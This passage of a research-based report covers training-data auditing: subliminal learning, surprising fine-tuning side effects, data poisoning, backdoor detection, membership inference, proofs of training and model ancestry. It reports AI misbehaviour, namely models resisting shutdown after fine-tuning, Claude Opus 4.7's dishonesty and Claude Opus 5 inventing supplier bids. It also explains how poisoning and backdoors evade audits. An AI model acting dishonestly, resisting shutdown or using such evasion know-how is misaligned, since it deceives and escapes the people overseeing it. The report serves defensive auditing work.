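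Subliminal learning also requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, or nearly the same. A file can therefore be harmless to one model and change another, so an auditor would need to know the lineage of both teacher and student as well as the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

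### An automated search for side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, which they had built by hand or found by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for datasets that would look like ordinary post-training material but produce a chosen behaviour that a reader would not expect.

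To measure the behaviour, they fine-tuned a model on the dataset, asked it *n* test questions and had an AI judge score the answers. The dataset's score is the average

E = (1/n) Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the model's answer to question xᵢ, and J is 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 depending on how clearly the answer shows the behaviour. To count, a dataset had to raise this score above the 95% confidence interval for the same model before fine-tuning.

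To measure naturalness, the researchers had another AI judge compare datasets in pairs and choose the one that looked more like real post-training data. They converted its choices into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. To measure surprise, they had AI auditors read each dataset and try to predict its effect, either by choosing from a list of behaviours or by offering up to four guesses of their own. The criteria conflict because the easiest way to teach a behaviour is to include examples of it, which a reader would notice.

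The eight target behaviours were:

- encouraging self-harm
- suggesting drinking and driving
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- speaking as a person from the past
- reacting to criticism with distress or anger
- favouring academic careers
- siding with a superior civilisation against humanity

The search had two stages. In the first, four automated methods wrote, rewrote or selected datasets of about 150 questions and answers. The researchers trained a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset and scored it with a fairly cheap judge. A long search against a single judge tends to find datasets that score well because of the judge's mistakes, so in the second stage Ye and colleagues scored the candidates again with stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI that had not been used in the search. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed, including at least 517 for each behaviour.

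One of the datasets for drinking and driving begins with four questions about cooking and one about explaining how to carry the one in addition. The answers are friendly and sensible. After the model was trained on all 150 examples, someone who was driving visiting friends asked it to plan a Saturday night. It suggested taking a cooler of beer and setting up a bar in the back seat. Fine-tuning raised the model's score for this behaviour from 0.102 to 0.224. All three AI auditors that chose from a list of possible behaviours failed to predict it.

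Ye and colleagues also trained five other models on every dataset, the largest with 14 billion weights. About 72% of the datasets produced their target behaviour in all five models. The share was 53% for datasets that no AI auditor had identified, compared with 84% for those that the auditors had identified. A side effect that is hard to foresee may therefore depend more on the particular model.

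### Experts and AI auditors as forecasters

Ye and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the effects. They recruited 25 machine learning researchers and selected 64 datasets, eight for each behaviour. Each participant read eight of these datasets and one obvious example as an attention check. For each dataset, they saw ten examples at first, could open all 150, and chose one of the eight behaviours. Four participants failed the check, and the other 21 made 168 predictions, with a median time of 2.6 minutes.

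The researchers were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, rather than 12.5%, because most datasets produced several of the behaviours and Ye and colleagues counted any of them as a correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials on the same datasets.

Both figures need careful interpretation because 43 of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Someone who always chose that answer without reading any data would have scored at least 67%, more than the experts did. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on almost anything made the small model discuss shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer as it had before. If only the behaviour the search targeted counts as correct, the experts scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The AI auditor did much better than the experts under either scoring method.

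An auditor in practice has no list of eight behaviours to choose from. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, read every dataset in the collection without such a list. Its best guess fully matched the target behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for 37%. For another 19%, none of its guesses matched. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) had concluded that neither people nor leading models could effectively spot such signals by reading. The newer results are more encouraging about models, mostly when they are given a list of behaviours to consider.

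The experts and the AI auditors tended to find the same datasets difficult. The experts scored 24 percentage points above guessing on datasets that all three AI auditors had identified, but only five points above on those that none had. This gives some support for using AI auditors to measure surprise.

### How far the collection generalises

The collection shows that many datasets with unexpected effects exist, but not how often they occur in practice. Ye and colleagues searched for them deliberately, using a model with 1.7 billion weights and about 150 examples at a time. Commercial developers train far larger models on far more examples, whose effects may cancel or reinforce one another. The datasets are also all synthetic, and each test consists of a single question and answer.

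Many of the effects are also weak. When Ye and colleagues retrained the small model on 540 datasets from a later release, 75% again raised the target behaviour above its original level, and 66% passed a stricter test. They had added the stricter test because ordinary post-training data could pass the original one for some behaviours. Almost all the datasets also produced at least one unintended behaviour, and the average was four.

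AI judges supplied most of the measurements, and they were not always consistent. When Ye and colleagues swapped the order of the two datasets in the naturalness comparisons, the judge changed its preference in 42% of the comparisons it had decided clearly both times. They reduced this noise by averaging over 16 comparisons for each dataset. Human participants agreed with the judge in 54% of comparisons, disagreed in 23% and saw no difference in the rest.

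The later release covers ten more behaviours, including siding with China when comparing countries. If the letter-sorting company's model favours China, the cause might therefore be fine-tuning data that an auditor would not consider political.

### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Ye and colleagues cite a commercial example, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained in business skills and in dealing with other AI agents that try to cheat it. In its report on the next model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic said it had found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Ye and colleagues call the training material a dataset, but Anthropic refers to training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Its staff therefore may not have had a fixed set of texts to read.

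Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8. In a simulated vending machine business, the new model no longer behaved in the same dishonest ways, but it earned less, fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Mowshowitz suspects that the change also made it more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the material it works on.

Anthropic designed the training, had complete access to it and employs people who study such effects, yet it released a model trained on the material. The case is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because Anthropic has not published a comparison of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, invented supplier bids in the same kind of simulation while setting a record for profit. Outsiders can't tell from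 that behaviour whether similar training was responsible.

### Data that change their effect in company

Auditors usually divide a large corpus into parts and check each one. Clarke and colleagues found that this can fail even if the auditor trains a separate model on each part. Some of their datasets had little effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with harmless examples of the same kind. In a Qwen model with eight billion weights, adding such examples to the old bird names raised the share of answers in a nineteenth-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%, but only for prompts that contained a particular name.

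Their explanation is that the model needs the contrast with harmless examples to tell which feature of the prompts goes with the unusual answers. It can then learn to give those answers only when that feature is present. In these experiments, adding clean data made the problem worse, although it would normally seem to dilute it. The researchers used small models and fine-tuning, so it is unclear how often this happens in a pretraining corpus, where most text has nothing to do with such examples.

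A trial run on one dataset is still worth doing, since the effects that Ye and colleagues found often appeared in several models. But even if the trial shows no such effects, the dataset may still produce them in a different mixture.

### How few documents an attacker needs

The side effects described so far were accidents or the work of researchers. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants harmful training data, often to create a backdoor. Developers long assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would be hard when it contains trillions of words.

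*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this assumption for pretraining. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data of 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, then tested whether a trigger made the models produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

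Gibberish is easy to measure and does little harm, and a subtler behaviour might need more poisoned documents. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The most capable models have far more than 13 billion weights. The main result still undermines the idea that a corpus is safe because an outsider could contribute only a tiny share of it.

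### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor who cannot read a whole corpus may read a random sample. Suppose the auditor reads 4,000 documents, the number that China's security standard requires, from a corpus of a billion and finds nothing wrong. If a fraction *p* of the corpus were bad, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.00075. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.075% of the documents are bad. That still allows 750,000 bad documents, 3,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

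Now suppose that someone has planted exactly 250 documents. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. To raise it to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 12 million documents. At a minute each, this would take 200,000 hours, roughly a century of full-time work for one person.

Even these figures hold only if the auditor recognises every bad document. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 0.15%. If the harm comes from examples as innocent as the cooking questions, the auditor may recognise none, and a clean sample then sets no upper limit.

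### What targeted search adds

In a targeted search, auditors look for something they already suspect. If all 250 planted documents contain a phrase that the letter-sorting company suspects, an exact search for it with infini-gram would find every one of them, which no random sample of a practical size could do.

A vaguer suspicion can also help. The company might have a program flag documents with odd repetitions, sudden changes of language or text from a source that strangers can edit. Suppose the program flags a million documents and catches 200 of the 250 planted ones. The auditor now draws the 4,000 documents from the flagged million, where one in 5,000 is bad, and the chance of finding at least one is

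1 − (1 − 200/1,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The same amount of reading now has a 55% chance of success instead of 0.1%. Reading 15,000 flagged documents would raise it to 95%.

This improvement depends on the program looking for the right features. If it doesn't, the million documents it flags may include none of the planted documents, and the auditor could read them all and find nothing. A targeted search also gives no estimate of how much bad text is in the documents it did not flag. A random sample is still useful for that, because it puts an upper bound on the overall share of recognisably bad text without relying on a guess about what to look for.

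Auditors looking for side effects have to start from a behaviour they suspect, since the documents themselves may not look suspicious. The test by Ye and colleagues suggests giving an AI auditor the dataset along with a list of behaviours that would matter to the buyer. The letter-sorting company might list favouring a government, revealing customers' details and ignoring complaints. *From Data to Behavior* goes further by proposing to estimate, before training, whether a whole dataset would cause an unwanted behaviour in a given model. It leaves the harder task of identifying the responsible examples to later work.

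### Looking for backdoors in the weights

If the training data are secret or too large to search, an auditor can still examine the model. Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor changes the weights whether or not anyone uses the trigger phrase, so the auditor might find the backdoor without guessing the phrase.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares suspect models with the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method ranks every token by how unusually the fine-tuning changed the model's response to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the highest-ranked word or word fragment was part of the trigger. However, an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Finding the trigger also did not locate the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original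 values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave an AI reviewer a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a Google model with 270 million weights, and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor and seven of 320 clean ones. If ten out of 10,000 models on a download site had such a backdoor, a reviewer with these error rates would flag eight or nine of them and about 220 clean models.

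The reviewer found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of added weights that many developers distribute instead of a whole model. It flagged 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters when given a simple comparison of what the original and altered models were likely to write on six ordinary tasks. Running the model, where that is safe, may therefore be more useful than studying its weights alone.

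Khilar ranks Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner as the best so far among methods that run the model, with 36 of 41 backdoored models detected and no false alarms. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce memorised poisoned examples, then searches them for repeated phrases that could be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, and it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor concerning Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it, and that text would not have activated the backdoor.

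The American intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on the same problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that weight analysis works best on small models when clean versions are available for comparison, and much less well on large ones. It describes large language models as an unsolved challenge and says that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, by learning misleading shortcuts from their data, so a trigger that an auditor finds was not necessarily planted by an attacker.

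The newer weight-based methods also need a trusted original. If the letter-sorting company downloads a stranger's fine-tuned version of Qwen, it can compare the weights with Alibaba's release to look for what the stranger changed. It cannot check Alibaba's own release this way, because it has no earlier, trusted version.

Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. These proofs do not cover an attacker who can only add text to the training data, and Khilar also cites an argument that an auditor could reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn from data. A publisher can therefore hide a backdoor more securely than a stranger who plants documents on the web. If the publisher wrote the backdoor directly into the weights, even a complete and accurate account of the training data would not reveal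 it.

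## Checking that the disclosed data were the data used

Publishing a corpus does not prove that the developer trained the model on it. An auditor has to check both the developer's claim that it used the disclosed data (inclusion) and its claim that it used no other data (exclusion).

Inclusion is easier to check than exclusion because the auditor has the disclosed texts and can test whether the model responds as if it had seen them. To establish exclusion, the auditor has to rule out texts that nobody has listed. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public data trust, describes a developer who trains a model first on privately scraped text and then on the trust's data. Tests for the trust's data could all succeed without revealing the private text. The letter-sorting company should worry most about this case, since a developer with something to hide would leave it out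 of the published corpus.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference uses a model's responses to test whether a given text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied it as a threat to privacy, for example to hospital patients whose records a developer had used for training. Auditors and copyright owners now hope to use the same tests as evidence.

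For a language model, the simplest score for a document d of T tokens is the average

s(d) = (1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training text, so a high score suggests that the developer used the document. But some documents, such as standard legal notices, score highly simply because they are easy to predict. A better test subtracts the score from a reference model, a similar model trained without the document.

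The auditor chooses a threshold and flags every document that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of used documents that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused documents that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen used document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

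A test with a 1% false positive rate produces about 100 false alarms over 10,000 documents if the developer used none of them. Suppose the developer used 20 of them, and the test catches 3.8% of used documents, the rate that Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The auditor would still get about 100 false alarms and would probably catch at most one of the 20. If the developer used 5,000 of the documents, the same test would flag about 190 used documents and 50 unused ones, so nearly 80% of the flags would be correct. The auditor usually doesn't know which of these situations applies.

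### Old text and new text

Early membership inference tests for language models reported AUCs of about 0.8. According to Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, these studies treated text from before a model's cut-off date as training data and newer text as unused. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that anyone can separate such texts without using the model, for instance by judging whether they date from before or after 2023. Much of the tests' early success may therefore have come from recognising new topics.

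Hayes and colleagues removed this shortcut by choosing the training documents at random from a single web corpus. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion weights and applied one of the strongest known tests, which compares a model's score for a document with the scores from 128 reference models. When the models read each document once, as is common in pretraining, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made documents easier to detect. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

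### A controlled test on OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues could run a more realistic experiment because OLMo is fully open and outsiders can reconstruct the order of its training data. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the one-billion-weight OLMo 2, replacing a little of the original text with the chosen documents. The Institute's own model served as a nearly perfect reference, since its training differed only in those places.

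Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not been trained on before. After the model was trained once on the inserted document, that document's score had risen more than its partner's in 85% of pairs. But the effect varied so much between documents that the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a false positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test had an AUC above 0.57.

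Some documents were easier to detect. The test detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, when its threshold was set for that site alone. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% when the model had trained on them once to 79% when it had trained on them eight times.

Detecting that the developer had used a whole collection was easier still, with 13 matched pairs giving an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. An auditor who could compare the model only with the version the Institute published from just before this training stage would need 87 pairs. The evidence also survived the official post-training that turned the model into an assistant, which left 89% of the average effect in place.

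The result depended heavily on the choice of comparison texts. Training on some scientific papers also raised the model's scores for similar papers outside the training data, by almost twice as much as training on a paper raised that paper's own score. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which were in the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not correct this error.

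### Whether such a test can prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the problem of finding comparison texts cannot be solved for closed commercial models. To state a test's false positive rate, the auditor has to know how the disputed text would have scored if the developer had left it out of the same model's training data. Outsiders cannot retrain the model to find out, and any substitute texts may differ from the disputed one in date, style or subject.

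Even an author's unpublished drafts may be a poor comparison for the published text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because its training data included reviews, news and encyclopedia pages about Harry Potter.

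Near-copies cause similar errors. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia model on news articles, which many websites republish with small changes. They set their test to give 1% false positives for articles with no near-copy in the training data, but it flagged 99.7% of unused articles that did have a near-copy there. Such a result would badly mislead a newspaper that wants to prove a developer took its own version of a story. It might not matter to the letter-sorting company if the company only wants to know whether the model learned from any version of a certain government statement.

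Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that a developer can also weaken these tests by paraphrasing text before training. They point out that the American court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) based its decision on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

Zhang and colleagues accept some other kinds of evidence as sound. For example, a publisher could choose one of 1,000 random strings and hide it in its web pages. A model that was not trained on that string would have at most a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%, of ranking it among the ten most probable of the 1,000. The publisher can calculate this without comparison texts because it knows how it chose the string. This method works only for pages that the publisher marked before the developer collected them.

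### The 2026 statistical framework

In November 2026 Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, proposed a procedure with mathematical limits on its errors. It addresses three questions:

- whether the developer used a particular document
- whether a collection as a whole shows signs of use
- which documents in the collection are suspicious

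The auditor splits each document into chunks and runs several membership tests on each chunk. The results are combined into one score per chunk, using weights learned from documents known to be in or out of the training data. Chunks with unusually strong scores get extra weight, because a model may have memorised only a few passages of a long document. Suppose one chunk in eight has a score that only one in 1,000 unused chunks would reach, and the other seven are ordinary. The strong chunk would barely change a simple average, but with the extra weight it dominates the document's score.

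To judge the document, the auditor compares its score with the scores of n similar documents that the developer is known not to have used:

p = (1 + number of unused documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If there are 99 unused documents and none scores as high as the document being tested, p is 0.01. An auditor who flags only documents with a p of 0.01 or less will wrongly flag an unused document at most 1% of the time.

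For a collection, the auditor measures how far its scores differ from those of the unused documents, then shuffles the two groups many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. This limits the rate of false alarms for collections that the developer did not use, for example to 5%. For the list of suspicious documents, Niu and colleagues use the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong accusations on the list. With 100 documents and a limit of 10%, the auditor sorts the p-values and finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is no more than r/1,000. The auditor then lists the r documents with the smallest p-values. A document would need a p-value of 0.001 or less to be listed alone, but ten documents with p-values of 0.01 could all be listed.

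These guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that swapping the scores of unused documents in the collection with those of the comparison documents must not change the probability of any result. The two groups must therefore be alike in topic, date, source, length and anything else that affects the score. Zhang and colleagues doubt that outsiders can meet this condition. Niu and colleagues prove that a small departure from exchangeability raises the error limits only slightly, but an auditor of a closed model would struggle to measure the departure.

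Three of the four case studies used models whose training data the researchers knew. The table gives the results. Its last two columns cover collections of 30 to 100 documents, and half the documents in each collection had been used in training.

| Documents | Training | Used documents flagged, at 1% false positives | Collections detected | Used documents listed as suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
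| Scientific papers from the Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 16% | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic text from Cosmopedia | Fine-tuning of Pythia, ten readings | 15% | 97% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical answers from HealthCareMagic | Fine-tuning of Llama 3.2, two readings | 53% | 100% | About 75% |

The method could therefore detect most collections of pretraining papers in which half the papers had been used, but it could identify few of the papers individually. It kept the share of wrong accusations below the 10% limit in the main tests. In a further test on the medical data, Niu and colleagues filled the comparison group with long answers, and the share rose above 10% when few documents in the collection had been used.

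The fourth study, on the BookTection set, tested only the scoring of individual books. It treated 105 books from 2021 or earlier as used in training and 60 books from 2023 as unused. Because the two groups differ in age, good results could partly come from the same shortcut that inflated the early tests.

### Memorised passages

Zhang and colleagues also accept a model's ability to recite a long, unusual passage as evidence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured recitation in 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is demanding because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce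 the whole continuation only 0.5% of the time.

Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*. All 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. A model's failure to reproduce a book is therefore poor evidence that its developer did not train on it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long passages of books from four commercial models despite their safeguards.

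A model can recite a passage even if its training corpus contained no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a model could complete, removed every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. The corpus still contained near-copies or fragments of many of these, and others followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. American models' ability to complete Chinese state-media phrases is therefore good evidence that they learned from that wording, but it does not show which web pages supplied it.

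### Proof of training data

None of these tests can detect a text that the auditor does not have. Examining the finished weights more closely would not help, because *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that different datasets can produce practically the same weights. To show that a text was not used, a developer needs a record of the training itself.

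Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed such a record, which they call a proof of training data. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of every item in the dataset. The hashes determine the random starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character of the data would change both.
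2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights.
3. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. For each segment of training, the auditor checks whether the checkpoint at its end predicts that segment's data unusually well. A model fits text most closely just after reading it, so an invented checkpoint lacks this pattern.
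5. The auditor chooses some segments, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

The comparison uses the relative error

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

where Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The auditor accepts the segment if this error is below a chosen tolerance.

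Choi and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, whose training they divided into 18 segments. The method exposed invented checkpoints and records spliced together from two training runs. It also flagged cases where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data.

Secretly added data, which matter most when checking that something was excluded from training, are harder to find. The check in step 4 misses them because the auditor does not know which texts to test. Repeating a segment can expose them, as it did when the researchers added 5% of computer code to one segment, but the auditor has to choose the right segment. If the developer used hidden data in 1% of segments and the auditor repeats 100 segments at random, the chance of including at least one affected segment is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the hidden data are in only one segment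 out of 10,000, the chance is 1%. An unusually large change in the weights may point to the right segment, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

The method therefore cannot yet detect a planted backdoor or a few copyrighted books. It would probably miss the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in pretraining experiments. It also misses small direct edits to the weights and does not cover reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training in which the model generates its own training data as it goes.

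Checking how well the checkpoints predict the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training if the auditor samples 1% of the data. Repeating segments of the training adds to this. The developer must also trust the auditor with its data, code and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) cites developers' likely refusal to share these as one reason an auditor cannot simply repeat the whole training run. The letter-sorting company could obtain such a proof for a model already on the market only if the developer had fixed the data order in the required way and kept the checkpoints.

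### Why honest re-runs differ

Two computers can do the same training and end with slightly different weights, because they round numbers after each operation and different kinds of graphics processor add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,010. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), these rounding differences can accumulate until two models give very different individual predictions, even though their overall accuracy is similar.

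Auditors therefore have to tolerate some error, which a dishonest developer might exploit. The developer could replace a batch of forbidden data in the record with permitted data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and blame the discrepancy on the hardware. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than those from hardware, so an auditor with a well-chosen tolerance would notice them, though a better method of forgery could go undetected.

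Other researchers are trying to remove the hardware differences altogether. *Hawkeye* (2026) uses an ordinary processor to reproduce the exact results of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, on several types of NVIDIA graphics processor. *Verde* (2025) describes a way to settle disputes between two parties who claim to have run the same training. A referee finds the first checkpoint at which they disagree. The parties then repeat only the segment of training that ends there, with more closely spaced checkpoints, and continue in rounds until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. With 100 checkpoints in each round, they repeat less than 1.1% of the training but have to store a few terabytes.

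Two proposals from 2026, *OVIG* and *SciCheck*, make the developer commit to its checkpoints by publishing a fingerprint of them. A random draw then selects which segments to repeat, so a developer who has cheated can no longer prepare honest checkpoints for just the segments that the auditor will examine.

### Repeating a public recipe

With a fully open model, outsiders can repeat part of the training without the developer's cooperation. The OLMo 2 experiment gives some idea of what they could learn. The Allen Institute had run the last stage of training several times on the same data in different orders. On text that was not in the training data, the log probability per token differed between two of these models by only 0.0001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. When Banaei and colleagues replaced 0.135% of the tokens, mostly with scientific papers, the log probability per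 token rose by an average of 0.024 on documents that were not in the training data but were of the same kinds as the inserted ones.

This suggests that an auditor who repeated the stage with the published data could notice tens of millions of undisclosed tokens, at least by testing the model on similar text. A few hundred planted documents would probably have too small an effect to notice. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat the earlier training on four trillion tokens, so a re-run like theirs would check only about 1% of all the training tokens.

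### Secure hardware and cryptographic certificates

A developer that wants to keep its data and weights secret could train the model inside a secure area of a processor. The processor can then sign a statement, called an attestation, about the program it ran. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that secure hardware alone cannot settle disputes about which data the developer used. The developer would also have to link the attestation to a record of the data and to cryptographic proofs about the training.

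A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this to language models, so that a developer can support a claim about a model without disclosing its weights or training data. The auditor chooses some test sequences, and the proof certifies how well the model does on them by a stated measure. The paper cautions against treating this certificate as a broader guarantee of the model's safety or provenance.

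## Finding which other models a model was built from

A developer can publish all its training text, and even prove that it used that text, without naming the other models its model was built from. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B, for example, began as weights from Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek trained those weights on answers from its R1 model, and NVIDIA then trained the result further. A list of NVIDIA's own datasets would leave out what Alibaba and DeepSeek contributed.

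### How one model enters another

The most direct way to build a model from another is to copy its weights. A developer downloads a finished model, then trains it further, merges it with another model, removes some of its weights, or stores them less precisely to save memory. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so anyone who has both models can compare their weights and see the resemblance.

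Distillation need not leave any such resemblance. In its formal version, the developer trains a new model, the student, to assign the same probabilities as an existing model, the teacher. At each point in a text, the student's error is

L = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

where q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible next token. The error is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the student started from different weights, its answers can come to match the teacher's while its weights stay quite different.

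Commercial services often return only the text of an answer, without the probabilities. The developer can then treat each token the teacher wrote as having a probability of 1, which reduces the formula to −log p(w), the ordinary error for training on text. Distilling a model through such a service is therefore the same as training on synthetic data the teacher wrote, and people often use the two names interchangeably.

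A model can also influence another without supplying any text. Developers may use it only as a judge or reward model, to score answers the new model writes. The new model then learns to write answers that score highly.

| Route | What the new model receives | Where an outsider might find traces |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited weights | The parent's parameters | Weights and behaviour |
| Distillation | The teacher's probabilities or answers | Behaviour |
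| Synthetic data | Text that another model wrote | Behaviour, and the dataset if it is public |
| Use as judge or reward model | Scores | Behaviour, if anywhere |

These routes matter for security as well as for credit. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning or passed from teacher to student through distillation. Researchers built these backdoors deliberately, so ordinary flaws may not persist in the same way. But a new publisher and more post-training are not enough to show that a model is free of its parent's problems.

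### Fingerprinting Nemotron and Qwen

Chang and colleagues chose NVIDIA's Nemotron family for their test of ancestry because its documentation lists the models' starting weights. Some of the models began as Qwen, some as Meta's Llama, and some as NVIDIA's own models.

The researchers used two kinds of fingerprint, which are compact descriptions of a model that a program can compare with others. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit calculates five measures from the weights and combines them into a score for how closely two models match. VAIL's method uses the model's behaviour instead of its weights. It runs each model on the same fixed tokens, takes its scores for possible next tokens, and fits a linear approximation of how the model turns input into output. The fingerprint lists the sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in particular directions.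 Comparing two lists gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

Cisco had fingerprints for 184 models and VAIL for 1,159, most of them open-weight. For each Nemotron model, the researchers ranked the other models in each catalogue by similarity. They then counted the Qwen models among the closest 15 in Cisco's catalogue and the closest 100 in VAIL's, about 8% of each.

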